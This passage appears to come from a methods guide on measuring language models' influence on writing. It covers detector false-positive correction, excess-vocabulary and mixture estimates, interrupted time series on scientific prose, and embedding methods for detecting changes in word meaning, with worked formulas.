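The match between Pew's 35 per cent and Dolezal's is partly a coincidence. Dolezal's figure is for sites that were new in mid-2025, whereas Pew's covers pages from December 2022 to July 2026, including early months when few people used ChatGPT. Both teams also used detectors from Pangram, so a flaw common to its models could affect both results. Still, in both studies the share was close to zero before ChatGPT and has grown a great deal since.

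### Using old pages to calibrate a detector

Pages from before ChatGPT show how often a detector raises false alarms on real web text. Pew's open model flagged about 1 per cent of the pages from 2021 and 2022. Earlier models may have written a few of them, but the commercial detector flagged far fewer pages, so most were probably false alarms.

A researcher can use this rate to correct the later results. The pages that a detector flags are the AI-written pages it catches plus the human pages it gets wrong:

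observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For July 2026, the observed share of AI-written pages is 10 per cent and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent. Assuming the detector catches 95 per cent of AI-written pages, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 9.6 per cent. The same correction raises the 35 per cent for newer pages to 36.2 per cent, because at that share the detector misses more AI-written pages than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

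The correction matters most when the true share is small. The false-positive rate has to come from the same kind of page. Bestvater and colleagues published results for four types of web address. The table applies the formula to each type, using that type's false-positive rate from 2021 and 2022 and again assuming 95 per cent detection.

| Address | Flagged, 2021–2022 | Flagged, first half of 2026 | Corrected share, 2026 |
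|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.07% | 9.35% | 8.8% |
| .org | 0.81% | 4.59% | 4.0% |
| .edu | 0.52% | 1.03% | 0.5% |
| .gov | 0.31% | 0.76% | 0.5% |

If a researcher used the general rate of 1 per cent for .edu pages, the corrected share would be 0.03 per cent, and university sites would appear to have almost no AI-written text. The .edu and .gov figures are still rough. The 2026 sample had only 669 .gov pages, so 0.76 per cent is about five pages.

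To measure the detection rate, a researcher needs text known to come from the models people currently use, including human drafts that a model has edited, because old pages contain hardly any AI-written text to detect. The researcher also has to repeat the test as new models come out. If the detector in the July 2026 example caught only 80 per cent of AI-written pages, the true share would be 11.4 per cent instead of 9.6.

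The false-positive rate may not stay at its old level either. If people pick up the habits of models, as the research on "delve" in speech suggests they might, a detector will flag more of the pages they write themselves. Suppose the rate for human pages rose from 1 to 3 per cent by 2026. The true share of machine-written pages would then be (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or 7.6 per cent, and a researcher who still used the old rate would count some human pages as machine-written.

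## Measuring change in vocabulary and style

Once two samples are comparable, the simplest change to measure is how often writers use particular words. Word use was already changing before ChatGPT, though, so researchers also have to estimate how often writers would have used each word without it.

### Excess vocabulary

During the pandemic, statisticians estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, published between 2010 and 2024, to calculate the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word at least once.

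To get the expected share for 2024, they extended the change between 2021 and 2022 forward by two years:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

The baseline leaves out 2023 because language models might already have affected that year's text. If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, the calculation treats the change as zero, which keeps the word's expected share from falling and makes the estimate of excess use more cautious.

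Suppose a word appears in 0.10 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 0.11 per cent in 2022. If its share keeps rising by 0.01 percentage points a year, its expected share in 2024 is 0.11 + 2 × 0.01, or 0.13 per cent. If the observed share is 0.90 per cent, the gap is 0.77 percentage points and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.13, or about 7.

The ratio is better for finding rare words, and the gap is better for common ones. A word that goes from 50 to 60 per cent of abstracts has a ratio of only 1.2, but the change affects one abstract in ten. In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28 and "underscores" had a ratio of 13.8. Among the common words that Kobak's team highlighted, "potential" had the largest gap, at 5.2 percentage points.

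The team ran the same calculation for every year from 2013, which shows how unusual 2024 was. They counted a word as "excess" if its gap was above 1 point or its ratio passed a threshold that was higher for rarer words. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above 1 point. There were 190 excess words in 2021, during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024.

The type of excess word also changed. The researchers sorted the words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. Nearly all the excess words from the pandemic were content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, such as "intricate" and "notably", and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new disease or laboratory technique can explain a sudden rise in nouns, but it can't easily explain a rise in verbs such as "showcasing".

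### From a gap to a share of papers

A gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a language model helped to write. Call that share β. Let h be the proportion of unassisted abstracts that contain the word, and m the proportion of assisted ones. The observed proportion s is a blend of the two, so β follows from the same formula that corrects a detector's results for false alarms:

β = (s − h) / (m − h)

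The projection gives h. The value of m is unknown but can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (s − h) / (1 − h), which is never smaller than the gap, s − h. If the projection is right and people had not started to use the word more on their own, the 5.2-point gap for "potential" means models helped with at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts in 2024.

Many assisted abstracts don't contain "potential", so Kobak's team counted abstracts that had any word from a set. A set of 291 less common style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

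The minimum was about 5 per cent for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 per cent for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Part of this difference may come from editing. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), a follow-up, used the tighter bound, (s − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, for example, 50 per cent of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33 per cent. Dividing the 17-point gap by the remaining 67 per cent gives a minimum assisted share of 25 per cent. The team then looked for sets of marker words so large that almost every assisted paper would contain at least one. This brings m close to 1, so they treated the result as an estimate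 of the true share and not just a minimum.

They applied the method to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers. They estimated that 31 per cent of abstracts showed signs of a model's help in 2024, more than twice the earlier minimum estimate, and 68 per cent in December 2025. For full papers, the estimate that month was 89 per cent, which counts any paper with even slight signs of help anywhere in the text. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

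This approach is weak when h is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a very small number. In countries where most people are native English speakers, 92 per cent of papers already contained at least one of the chosen words in 2022, and 96 per cent did in 2025. From this the team estimated that models had helped with 37 per cent of the papers. If the expected share for 2025 was 93.5 per cent, the formula gives 2.5 / 6.5, or 38 per cent. If it was 94.5 per cent, the formula gives 1.5 / 5.5, or 27 per cent. A one-point error in the projection therefore changes the result by 11 points.

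Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 points. But they gave the simulation accurate frequencies for human writing, so it did not test their projection of those frequencies, which is a straight line fitted to 2018–2022. They accept that the projection becomes less reliable every year, since people may copy models' style or deliberately avoid it. They take some reassurance from a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70 per cent of respondents said they used models for help with writing. The finding that most biomedical papers now involve a model is credible, but the exact figure of 89 per cent is much less certain.

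### The mixture estimate

Researchers can also measure m directly, by having a model write text and counting the words in it. Liang, Izzo and colleagues did this for peer reviews of research papers in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). They counted the words in reviews from before ChatGPT and in reviews a model wrote of the same kind of papers, then looked for the mix of the two that best matched newer reviews.

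The calculation is simple for a single word. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of model sentences. If it appears in 2 per cent of the new sentences, the model's share of those sentences is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25 per cent.

To use many words at once, the researchers calculate how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a model had, Q(x). Each is a product of word rates. For every word on the list, they multiply by the word's rate if the sentence contains it, and by one minus that rate if it doesn't. They then choose the share α that makes the whole collection of new sentences most probable, which means maximising this sum:

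Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

Unlike a detector, the method doesn't have to decide who wrote each sentence. It wrongly assumes that words occur independently of one another, so the researchers tested it on human and model text they had mixed in known proportions. Its estimates of the share of model text were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share.

At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the estimated share of sentences in peer reviews that a language model had substantially modified rose from 1.6 per cent in the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6 per cent in reviews for the 2024 conference. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase.

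Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method to 1.12 million papers. A model given only a title will invent results, so they had the model outline a real paragraph and then write a new one from the outline. The human and model reference texts therefore covered much the same content and differed mainly in style. The researchers estimated that the share of sentences modified by a language model had reached 22.5 per cent in computer science abstracts and 7.7 per cent in mathematics abstracts by September 2024.

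The method also gave 2.4 per cent for computer science abstracts from November 2022, when the true share must have been close to zero, so a result of 3 per cent in a later month would mean very little. Having a model proofread abstracts raised the estimate by only about 1 point, so the method mostly measures heavier rewriting. Its results are lower than Holzwarth's partly because Holzwarth's include light editing and count whole abstracts or papers instead of sentences.

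### When a reference is out of date

Both the human and the model reference can go out of date, which can cause large errors. In the single-word example, suppose people have started using the word in 1.5 per cent of their sentences for reasons unrelated to models. The true model share is then (2 − 1.5) / (5 − 1.5), or about 14 per cent, but a researcher who uses the old human reference will still report 25 per cent.

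If people's habits have stayed the same but the newest models use the word in only 3 per cent of sentences, the true share is (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 50 per cent. Using the old model reference again gives 25 per cent. Because the two errors work in opposite directions here, they could cancel out and make the estimate look right by accident.

The choice of model and prompt affects the estimate even when everything is recent. According to Holzwarth's team, two groups applied mixture methods to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35 and 18 per cent. Liang and colleagues advise using the model that writers most likely used at the time. Repeating the estimate with several models and prompts and reporting the range would be better still. The human reference is harder to renew because nobody can be sure that a large new collection is free of model text, but researchers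 can at least project the old word rates forward.

A language model trained only on old text can also serve as a reference. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, on text from before 2022 and compared it with Llama 3, released in 2024. They measured how improbable a new text was under each model, per character, and took the difference. A text that the newer model predicts well but the older one predicts poorly has some recent feature.

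By mid-2023 the difference had grown by 23 per cent in messages on the chat service Discord and by 15 per cent in computer science papers. It later fell to 18 and 12 per cent below those peaks. Llama 3's training data also covers more recent events, so new topics could widen the difference without any change in style. Doshi and Li adjusted the Discord results for topic and still found the pattern, but their finding is weaker evidence about style than a count of named features.

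The average also hid differences in how users changed. Among 2,100 Discord users, 18 per cent moved towards the newer model's style, 21 per cent stayed as far from it as before or moved further away, and 41 per cent changed their style only moderately but wrote more about AI.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series shows whether a feature began to change at a different rate after a certain date. It works for any feature with a monthly average, such as sentence length, and needs no text written by a model.

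Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used it on the titles and abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers that authors post before formal publication. Three of their four collections came from arXiv and began in January 2015: artificial intelligence, quantitative biology and statistics. The fourth came from medRxiv, a server for medical research, and began in June 2019. All four ran to April 2026. For each feature they fitted this regression:

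yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the feature's average in month t. Iₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and Tₜ counts the months since November 2022. The other terms are:

- β₀, the level at the start of the series
- β₁, the monthly change before November 2022
- β₂, any sudden jump in November 2022
- β₃, the difference between the monthly change after that date and the monthly change before it
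- εₜ, the part of that month's average that the line doesn't explain

Suppose the average word in a field's abstracts was getting longer by 0.001 syllables a month, and β₃ is 0.003. Words are now getting longer by 0.004 syllables a month. If there was no sudden jump, after two years they are 24 × 0.003, or 0.072, syllables longer than the earlier trend would have made them.

To compare features with different units, Hubarava and Ineichen converted β₃ to a yearly figure and divided it by the standard deviation of the feature's monthly values before November 2022. The sign of the result shows whether the trend turned upwards (positive) or downwards (negative).

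| Feature | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "across" | 6.10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.10 |
| Syllables per word | 4.15 | 3.78 | 2.75 | 1.24 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | −3.50 | −3.41 | −2.56 | −0.87 |
| Maximum depth of sentence tree | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| Hedging words, such as "may" | −1.31 | −0.56 | −0.98 | 0.81 |

All of these changes are statistically significant. Words have become longer at a faster rate in every field, and this explains most of the fall in readability. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

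grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In a readability formula that gives a school grade, an extra 0.04 syllables per word can add almost half a grade. In abstracts of AI papers, the yearly change in grade was 0.54 higher after November 2022 than before, and word length accounted for 82 per cent of the difference. In medical abstracts, the yearly change was 0.17 higher. These formulas don't measure understanding, and a specialist may find a long technical word easier than a short vague one.

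Sentence trees have become shallower. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree whose depth is the number of words in its longest chain. In "results of the trial in the clinic", the six-word chain runs from "results" through "of", "trial", "in" and "clinic" to the second "the". In "clinic trial results", the chain has three words. The counts suggest a shift towards this compact style. In AI abstracts, words like "the" attached to a noun after a preposition fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words, and in medicine they fell from 33.4 to 22.1. Nobody checked the parser's work by hand on these collections, but the same program analysed every year.

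Hedging became less common relative to its earlier trend in the three arXiv collections but more common in medicine. "Underscore" had one of the largest changes in medicine and no significant change in any arXiv field. The standardised figures can exaggerate some differences between fields because they depend on how steady a feature was in the baseline period. The yearly change in grade level increased by almost the same amount in AI and quantitative biology, 0.54 and 0.55 grades a year, but the standardised figures are 3.44 and 2.79.

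A shift in research topics could also produce longer words, so Hubarava and Ineichen repeated the analysis within topics and found similar changes in many of them. Changes in titles matched those in abstracts less well. In quantitative biology, the two changed in the same direction for only 51 per cent of features, about what chance would produce, so these results shouldn't be extended to scientific writing in general.

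The researchers also ran a placebo test with false break dates in January of each year from 2018 to 2021. November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was word length in statistics, where January 2021 gave 3.20 and November 2022 gave 2.75. Some other false dates came close, such as January 2021 for word length in AI abstracts, which gave 3.75 compared with 4.15 for November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that some of the drift had begun earlier. But in a series that continues to 2026, a break placed in 2021 will also pick up part of a real change in late 2022. Ending the series in October 2022 would keep that change out of the placebo test. Even a clear break in November 2022 would not identify its cause, since translation tools and editorial habits were also changing.

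### Why marker words expire

Hubarava and Ineichen found no significant change of slope for "delve", the best-known marker word, in any of their four collections. Its use rose steeply and then fell, and a single straight line after 2022 averages out the rise and fall. To catch temporary rises, they also projected each feature's earlier trend forward and measured the average gap between the projected and observed values over 2023 and 2024.

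In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) used the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers to date the fall in ChatGPT's favored words more precisely. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline around April 2024, just after researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. "Significant", which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept falling.

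The most likely explanation for the fall is that authors heard about the telltale words and removed them. The fall began before May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the new model that another group had suggested as the cause. Authors can also tell a model which words to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four words, it used them less often, although some still appeared.

Holzwarth's estimate of language model use in biomedical abstracts, which draws on a large set of words, rose from 31 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2025. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that people were giving up language models in 2024. Less conspicuous words can also stop being reliable markers. "Additionally" was still rising in Geng and Trotta's data, which end in December 2024, but it shows no lasting acceleration in Hubarava and Ineichen's, which run 16 months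 longer.

A study should measure structural features, such as word length and parse-tree depth, as well as marker words, because authors can remove marker words more easily. An author can simply delete "delve", but few would notice that their parse trees had become shallower, and changing that would mean rewriting whole sentences. Structural features may still shift when a new model builds its sentences differently. They are also less specific to AI use than marker words, since a journal could change them all at once by shortening its word limit. The evidence is most convincing when both kinds of feature change at about the same time.

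### Dashes and stock phrases on the web

Pew Research Center counted four features of AI-written text in the pages from its web sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the uses of each feature per 10,000 words. An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in "red, white, and blue". Pew's AI vocabulary is a list of 27 words and phrases, from "tapestry" and "delve" to everyday words such as "key".

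| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

All four have become more common, but at different times. AI vocabulary almost doubled during 2023 and has risen only slowly since. Em dashes were below their starting level in late 2024, then more than doubled, so a list of AI habits drawn up in 2023 would have missed their rise. These counts can't measure how far web writing has moved from a human baseline without figures from before ChatGPT.

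### Signs of a bad analysis

Comparing only two points in time is the most common fault. Pew correctly reported that use of its AI vocabulary had more than doubled since early 2023, but the increase is only 21 per cent when measured from the second half of that year. For em dashes, the later start raises the measured increase from 93 per cent to 166 per cent. The early figures may also be unreliable, since few pages published after ChatGPT's release existed by then.

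Projections from two points are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose a common word appears in 30 per cent of abstracts in 2021 and 31 per cent in 2022, so that Kobak's formula gives 33 per cent for 2024. If the pandemic made the 2021 figure half a percentage point too low, the projection should have been 32 per cent. With an observed share of 36 per cent, the gap is then 4 points instead of 3. An error of this size makes little difference for "delves", which became 28 times as common as expected, but it matters for ordinary words. Holzwarth's line is less sensitive to such errors because it is fitted to 60 months.

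A second mistake is to choose words because they became more common and then use the same data to show that they did. In any large vocabulary, some words will become more common by chance, and a researcher who keeps only those will always find an increase. Kobak's team chose their words from the same 2024 abstracts in which they measured them. Their defence is that the same search found far fewer words in every earlier year, and that chance differences are tiny with more than a million abstracts a year. In a small study, this mistake could account for the whole result. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the words from half of the documents and measuring them in the other half, or by choosing them from text that a model has edited, as Yakura's team did for their study of speech.

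The third is to run many tests without correcting for their number. Hubarava and Ineichen measured 76 features in four collections, which makes 304 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 15 would seem significant even if nothing had changed. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. For the eight readability measures in one collection, the limits rise in equal steps from 0.00625 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher finds the highest-ranked p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Hubarava and Ineichen compared each feature in each collection with its projected trend for 2023 and 2024, and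 174 of the 304 differences were still significant after this correction.

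## Measuring change in what words mean

Word counts miss any change in meaning that leaves a word about as common as before. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, give an example with samples of the word "cell" from two periods:

| Sense of "cell" | Uses in the earlier text | Uses in the later text |
|---|---|---|
| Small room | 12 | 4 |
| Unit of a living thing | 18 | 11 |
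| Phone | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

If both texts are the same length, "cell" is only 10 per cent more common in the later one. But more than half of its uses there have a sense that was missing from the earlier text.

Researchers can't read every use of every word in a large baseline, so they draw on an old idea in linguistics and infer a word's meaning from the words that appear near it. In the early twentieth century, "broadcast" often appeared near "seed" and "scatter" because it meant throwing seed across a field. Later it appeared near "radio" and "transmit". The words whose neighbors have changed most are the best candidates for a change in meaning.

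### Comparing word embeddings from two periods

The standard older method comes from Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*:

1. Train a separate set of word embeddings on the text from each period. A program such as word2vec starts by giving each word a list of random numbers, then adjusts the lists until each word's numbers predict the words around it. Hamilton's team used 300 numbers per word and looked at four words on either side. Words that keep similar company end up with similar lists.
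2. Rotate one set of embeddings onto the other.
3. Measure the distance between each word's old and new embeddings.

The rotation is necessary because the directions in each set are arbitrary. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "river" at (1, 0) and "boat" at (0.8, 0.6) in the first set, and "river" at (0, 1) and "boat" at (−0.6, 0.8) in the second. Each word seems to have moved by 90 degrees, but the angle between them is the same in both sets, so their relationship hasn't changed. Rotating the first set by 90 degrees removes the false movement.

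With real embeddings, the method for finding the best rotation is called orthogonal Procrustes:

R = argmin ‖QA − B‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

A and B hold the old and new embeddings, with one column per word in the same order. Q can be any matrix that rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, and R is the one that leaves the smallest total squared difference between the two sets. A computer can find R directly by factorising BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ (a singular value decomposition), which gives R = UVᵀ. If a word's old embedding is a and its new one is b, the distance it has moved is:

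distance = 1 − (Ra · b) / (‖Ra‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Hamilton's team listed the ten words whose embeddings changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that seven had really changed meaning. "Gay" was one, and another was "headed", which went from describing the top of something to describing a direction of travel. "Romance" made the list only because some of the scanned books had advertisements on their covers. With another type of embedding, "male" came near the top because writers had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. Its meaning hadn't changed, but new associations like this can be evidence of changing attitudes.

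### Comparing individual uses

Word2vec gives "cell" a single embedding per period, which blends the word's meanings in prisons, biology and phones. Newer models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, use the whole sentence to produce a separate embedding for each use of a word. Researchers can then compare these embeddings across periods in two main ways.

The simpler way is to take many pairs of uses, one from each period, and average the distance between the two uses in each pair. A word with several senses will have a high average even if its meaning hasn't changed, so the researcher also needs the average distance between uses from the same period.

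The alternative is to group the uses into clusters, treat each cluster as a sense, and compare how common each sense is in the two periods. A usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

For each sense, p and q are its shares of the uses in the earlier and later periods, and m is the average of p and q. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the periods have no senses in common. For "cell" in the table above, it is 0.60. Clusters are easier to interpret than an average distance because a researcher can read the sentences in each one, but the program may split one sense in two or merge two senses.

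### Testing the methods against human judgements

SemEval-2020 Task 1 was a competition to detect changes in word meaning in English, German, Latin and Swedish. For English, the organisers compared text from 1810–1860 with text from 1960–2010 and chose 37 words, only some of which had changed meaning.

The organisers took up to 100 uses of each word from each period. For the three modern languages, native speakers read pairs of uses and rated how closely the meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). Two hundred uses make 19,900 pairs, so people rated only some of them. A program then grouped the uses into senses, keeping pairs rated 3 or 4 together and pairs rated 1 or 2 apart as far as possible. A word counted as having gained a sense if that sense appeared at most twice in the earlier sample and at least five times in the later one. The organisers also ranked the words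 by Jensen–Shannon distance. The work took about 100,000 judgements and 1,000 hours.

The main score is the correlation between a system's ranking of the words and the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In 2020 the best score for English was 0.436. The best system with one embedding per word averaged 0.527 over the four languages, while the best with an embedding for each use averaged 0.374.

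That order has since reversed. In *ReFRAME or Remain*, a comparison by Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), XL-LEXEME had the top English score, 0.757. This 2023 model was trained to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The team's own method, which counts the kinds of situation a word helps to describe, scored only 0.306, but it lets a researcher see exactly which uses produced the result. Other researchers have turned to explaining the changes. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) describes models that write a dictionary-style definition for each new sense.

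XL-LEXEME's score of 0.757 is uncertain because the test used only 37 words. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with that many words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.71. The same formula gives roughly 0.57 to 0.87 for XL-LEXEME. The paper also reports errors in the data, such as "landing" in "without landing" labelled as the noun "land". The competition supplied a short list of words, so it did not test whether a system can find the few changed words in a whole vocabulary. Its two English periods were also a century apart, and a method that can detect that "plane" came to mean an aircraft may miss a slight shift between 2022 and 2026.

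### Apparent change where none is possible

Hamilton's team had used their method to propose that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and that words with many senses change faster than words with few. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these proposed laws on text where no change could have occurred. They took fiction from 1900 to 1999 and shuffled it so that each supposed decade contained an even mixture of text from the whole century.

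Words still seemed to change meaning in the shuffled text. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text, so nearly all of the first law came from the method. A rare word's embedding is based on few examples, so chance differences between samples move it further. Most of the second law also came from the method. Frequency and number of senses together explained 68 per cent of the variation in apparent change in the real text and 60 per cent in the shuffled text. A third proposed law, that typical members of a category (such as "robin" among birds) change less, was much weaker than earlier work had claimed. Some real effect may remain in each case, but it is far smaller than the original results suggested.

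This is a particular problem for research on language models, because the words of most interest have changed so much in frequency. "Delve" could appear to have changed meaning just because the later sample has many more examples of it. Schlechtweg and colleagues balanced the test words in their competition for frequency, but many systems still gave higher change scores to rare words and to words whose frequency had changed. Researchers can reduce the bias by using the same number of examples of a word from each period.

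The rotation adds noise of its own. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) avoided it by training one set of embeddings on all periods together. They attached a date to each word under study, so that "computer" in the 1920s and in the 1960s counted as different words. To estimate how much of the movement was genuine, they subtracted the average movement in shuffled text from the average movement in real text. The difference was 0.059 with dated words and 0.033 with rotation.

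### Finding the noise floor with random splits

A random split of the baseline shows how far each word appears to move when its meaning has not changed:

1. Divide the baseline at random into two halves, each as large as the samples in the real comparison. Smaller halves would give a floor that is too high.
2. Keep each document whole, and preferably each author. If sentences from one article end up in both halves, the halves will be too alike and the floor will be too low.
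3. Run the full method on the two halves, including any rotation, and record how far each word moves.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and calculate the mean and standard deviation for each word separately, since rare words have higher floors.

Suppose a word moves 0.18 between the baseline and a sample from 2026. In 200 random splits of the baseline, it moved 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The move of 0.18 is (0.18 − 0.12) / 0.03 = 2 standard deviations above that average. If the distances follow a normal distribution, an unchanged word would move at least that far about 2.3 per cent of the time. For a word the researcher chose in advance, this is moderate evidence of a change.

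If the word instead came from a search of 10,000 words, the same result is almost no evidence that its meaning changed. Even if no word had changed, about 230 of them would move at least 2 standard deviations above their floors. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, this word would count as changed only if about 4,550 of the 10,000 had p-values at least as small. If it were the only word that had really changed, it would need a p-value of 0.000005, so it would have to move about 0.25 instead of 0.18. The researcher can't estimate such a small probability directly from 200 splits, and would have to run far more or assume that the normal distribution is accurate that far into its tail.

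In *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021) compared Reddit posts by Liverpool football fans from 2011–2013 with posts from 2017. "Shovel" appeared 5 times in the earlier posts and 35 times in the later ones, and its average embedding moved 0.104. They reassigned the 40 uses to the two periods at random many times, and 2.1 per cent of the reassignments gave a distance at least that large. Correcting for the 97 words they tested raised the p-value from 0.021 to 0.061, so they attributed the movement to chance.

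Liu and colleagues also tested how often their method missed real changes. They planted 500 changes in copies of the Reddit data by replacing one word with another in some sentences. With the correction, the method reported fewer than 190 words each time, and at least 96 per cent of the top 177 were real. It missed most of the planted changes, though some of these involved only one extra use. Anyone who reports that no words have changed should run a similar test to show how large a change they could have detected.

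A random split measures only chance differences between samples. A researcher can also compare two periods within the baseline, such as 2015–2018 and 2019–2022, to see how much ordinary events and fashions change a word's meaning.

### What studies have found since 2022

There is very little research on whether language models have changed what words mean, and no clear case where they have. The most direct study, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to December 2024.

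Miletić and Falk trained word2vec on each period and measured how similar each word was, on average, to its 100 nearest neighbours. This needs no rotation, because all the comparisons are within one period. A rise in average similarity suggests that writers use the word in a narrower range of contexts, and a fall suggests a wider range. "Ensure" became narrower, and "utilize" became slightly broader. They then used a newer model, ModernBERT, to sort up to 1,000 uses of each word per period into eight clusters. They describe a more recent cluster for "ensure" in which the word means "guarantee" and usually concerns the quality of something, such as a dataset. The meaning of "utilize" seems to have moved from using something to its full potential towards simply using it.

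These shifts are small. In that "ensure" cluster, 57 per cent of uses came from the later period. If the eight clusters were equal in size, each would hold about 250 uses, and 57 per cent would be only about two standard errors above an even split. An older cluster, with 65 per cent of its uses from the earlier period, is more convincing. But Miletić and Falk did not report a shuffled or random-split control, and both words had become more common, which can itself distort the measurements.

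The evidence linking this change to language models is weaker still. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, and the edits increased the frequency of many of the general words that had become more common in later papers. This is good evidence that models affect how often researchers use those words. But Miletić and Falk did not check whether the edited passages used "ensure" in the narrower sense, which would have tested the change in meaning more directly.

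*DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) is a much larger resource, with web pages in 41 languages from crawls in 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024, and up to a million pages per language in each period. In the earliest English pages, the nearest neighbours of "AI" mostly concerned characters in video games. By 2020–2021 they included chatbots and robots, and by 2024 ChatGPT and generative AI. The use of "remote" changed most between the first two periods, when the pandemic made remote work common. These examples show that the method can detect recent changes, but people would have begun to use "AI" differently even if they had written every page themselves. The later crawls also contain many old pages, which makes real changes look smaller. Fedorova and colleagues left a full search for changed words to future work.

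Language models can also change the meaning of a whole text while every word keeps its usual sense. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models moved essays further from their original meaning than human revisers did, but this finding is not evidence about word senses.

### When the measuring model has read newer text

Embedding models trained on recent text can hide the changes they are supposed to measure. ModernBERT came out in December 2024, so its training text may include both new senses of words and writing by chatbots. It may therefore place a word in a sentence from 2019 closer to its 2024 meaning than a reader in 2019 would have. Schlechtweg and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such extra knowledge was one reason the contextual models did badly. Fedorova and colleagues similarly warn that models predicting a missing word can fill a gap in a text from 2011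 with a name that nobody had heard of until years later.

A random split can't reveal this bias, because the same model processes both halves. An older model such as the original BERT can't have learned from ChatGPT's output, but it also wasn't trained on text that used "prompt" for an instruction to a chatbot, and might group that use with prompting an actor. Asking a chatbot directly is no better. *Corpora and AI / LLMs* found that chatbots gave convincing answers about changes in phrases and meanings since 2010, but these often did not match the data.

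The safest check is to train word2vec from scratch on each period, so that the model learns only from the samples. Word2vec needs plenty of text and blends a word's senses together, so researchers can use it alongside two contextual models, one from before the cutoff and one recent. If a change shows up only with the recent model, they should read the sentences containing the word before reporting the change.

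## Measuring homogenisation

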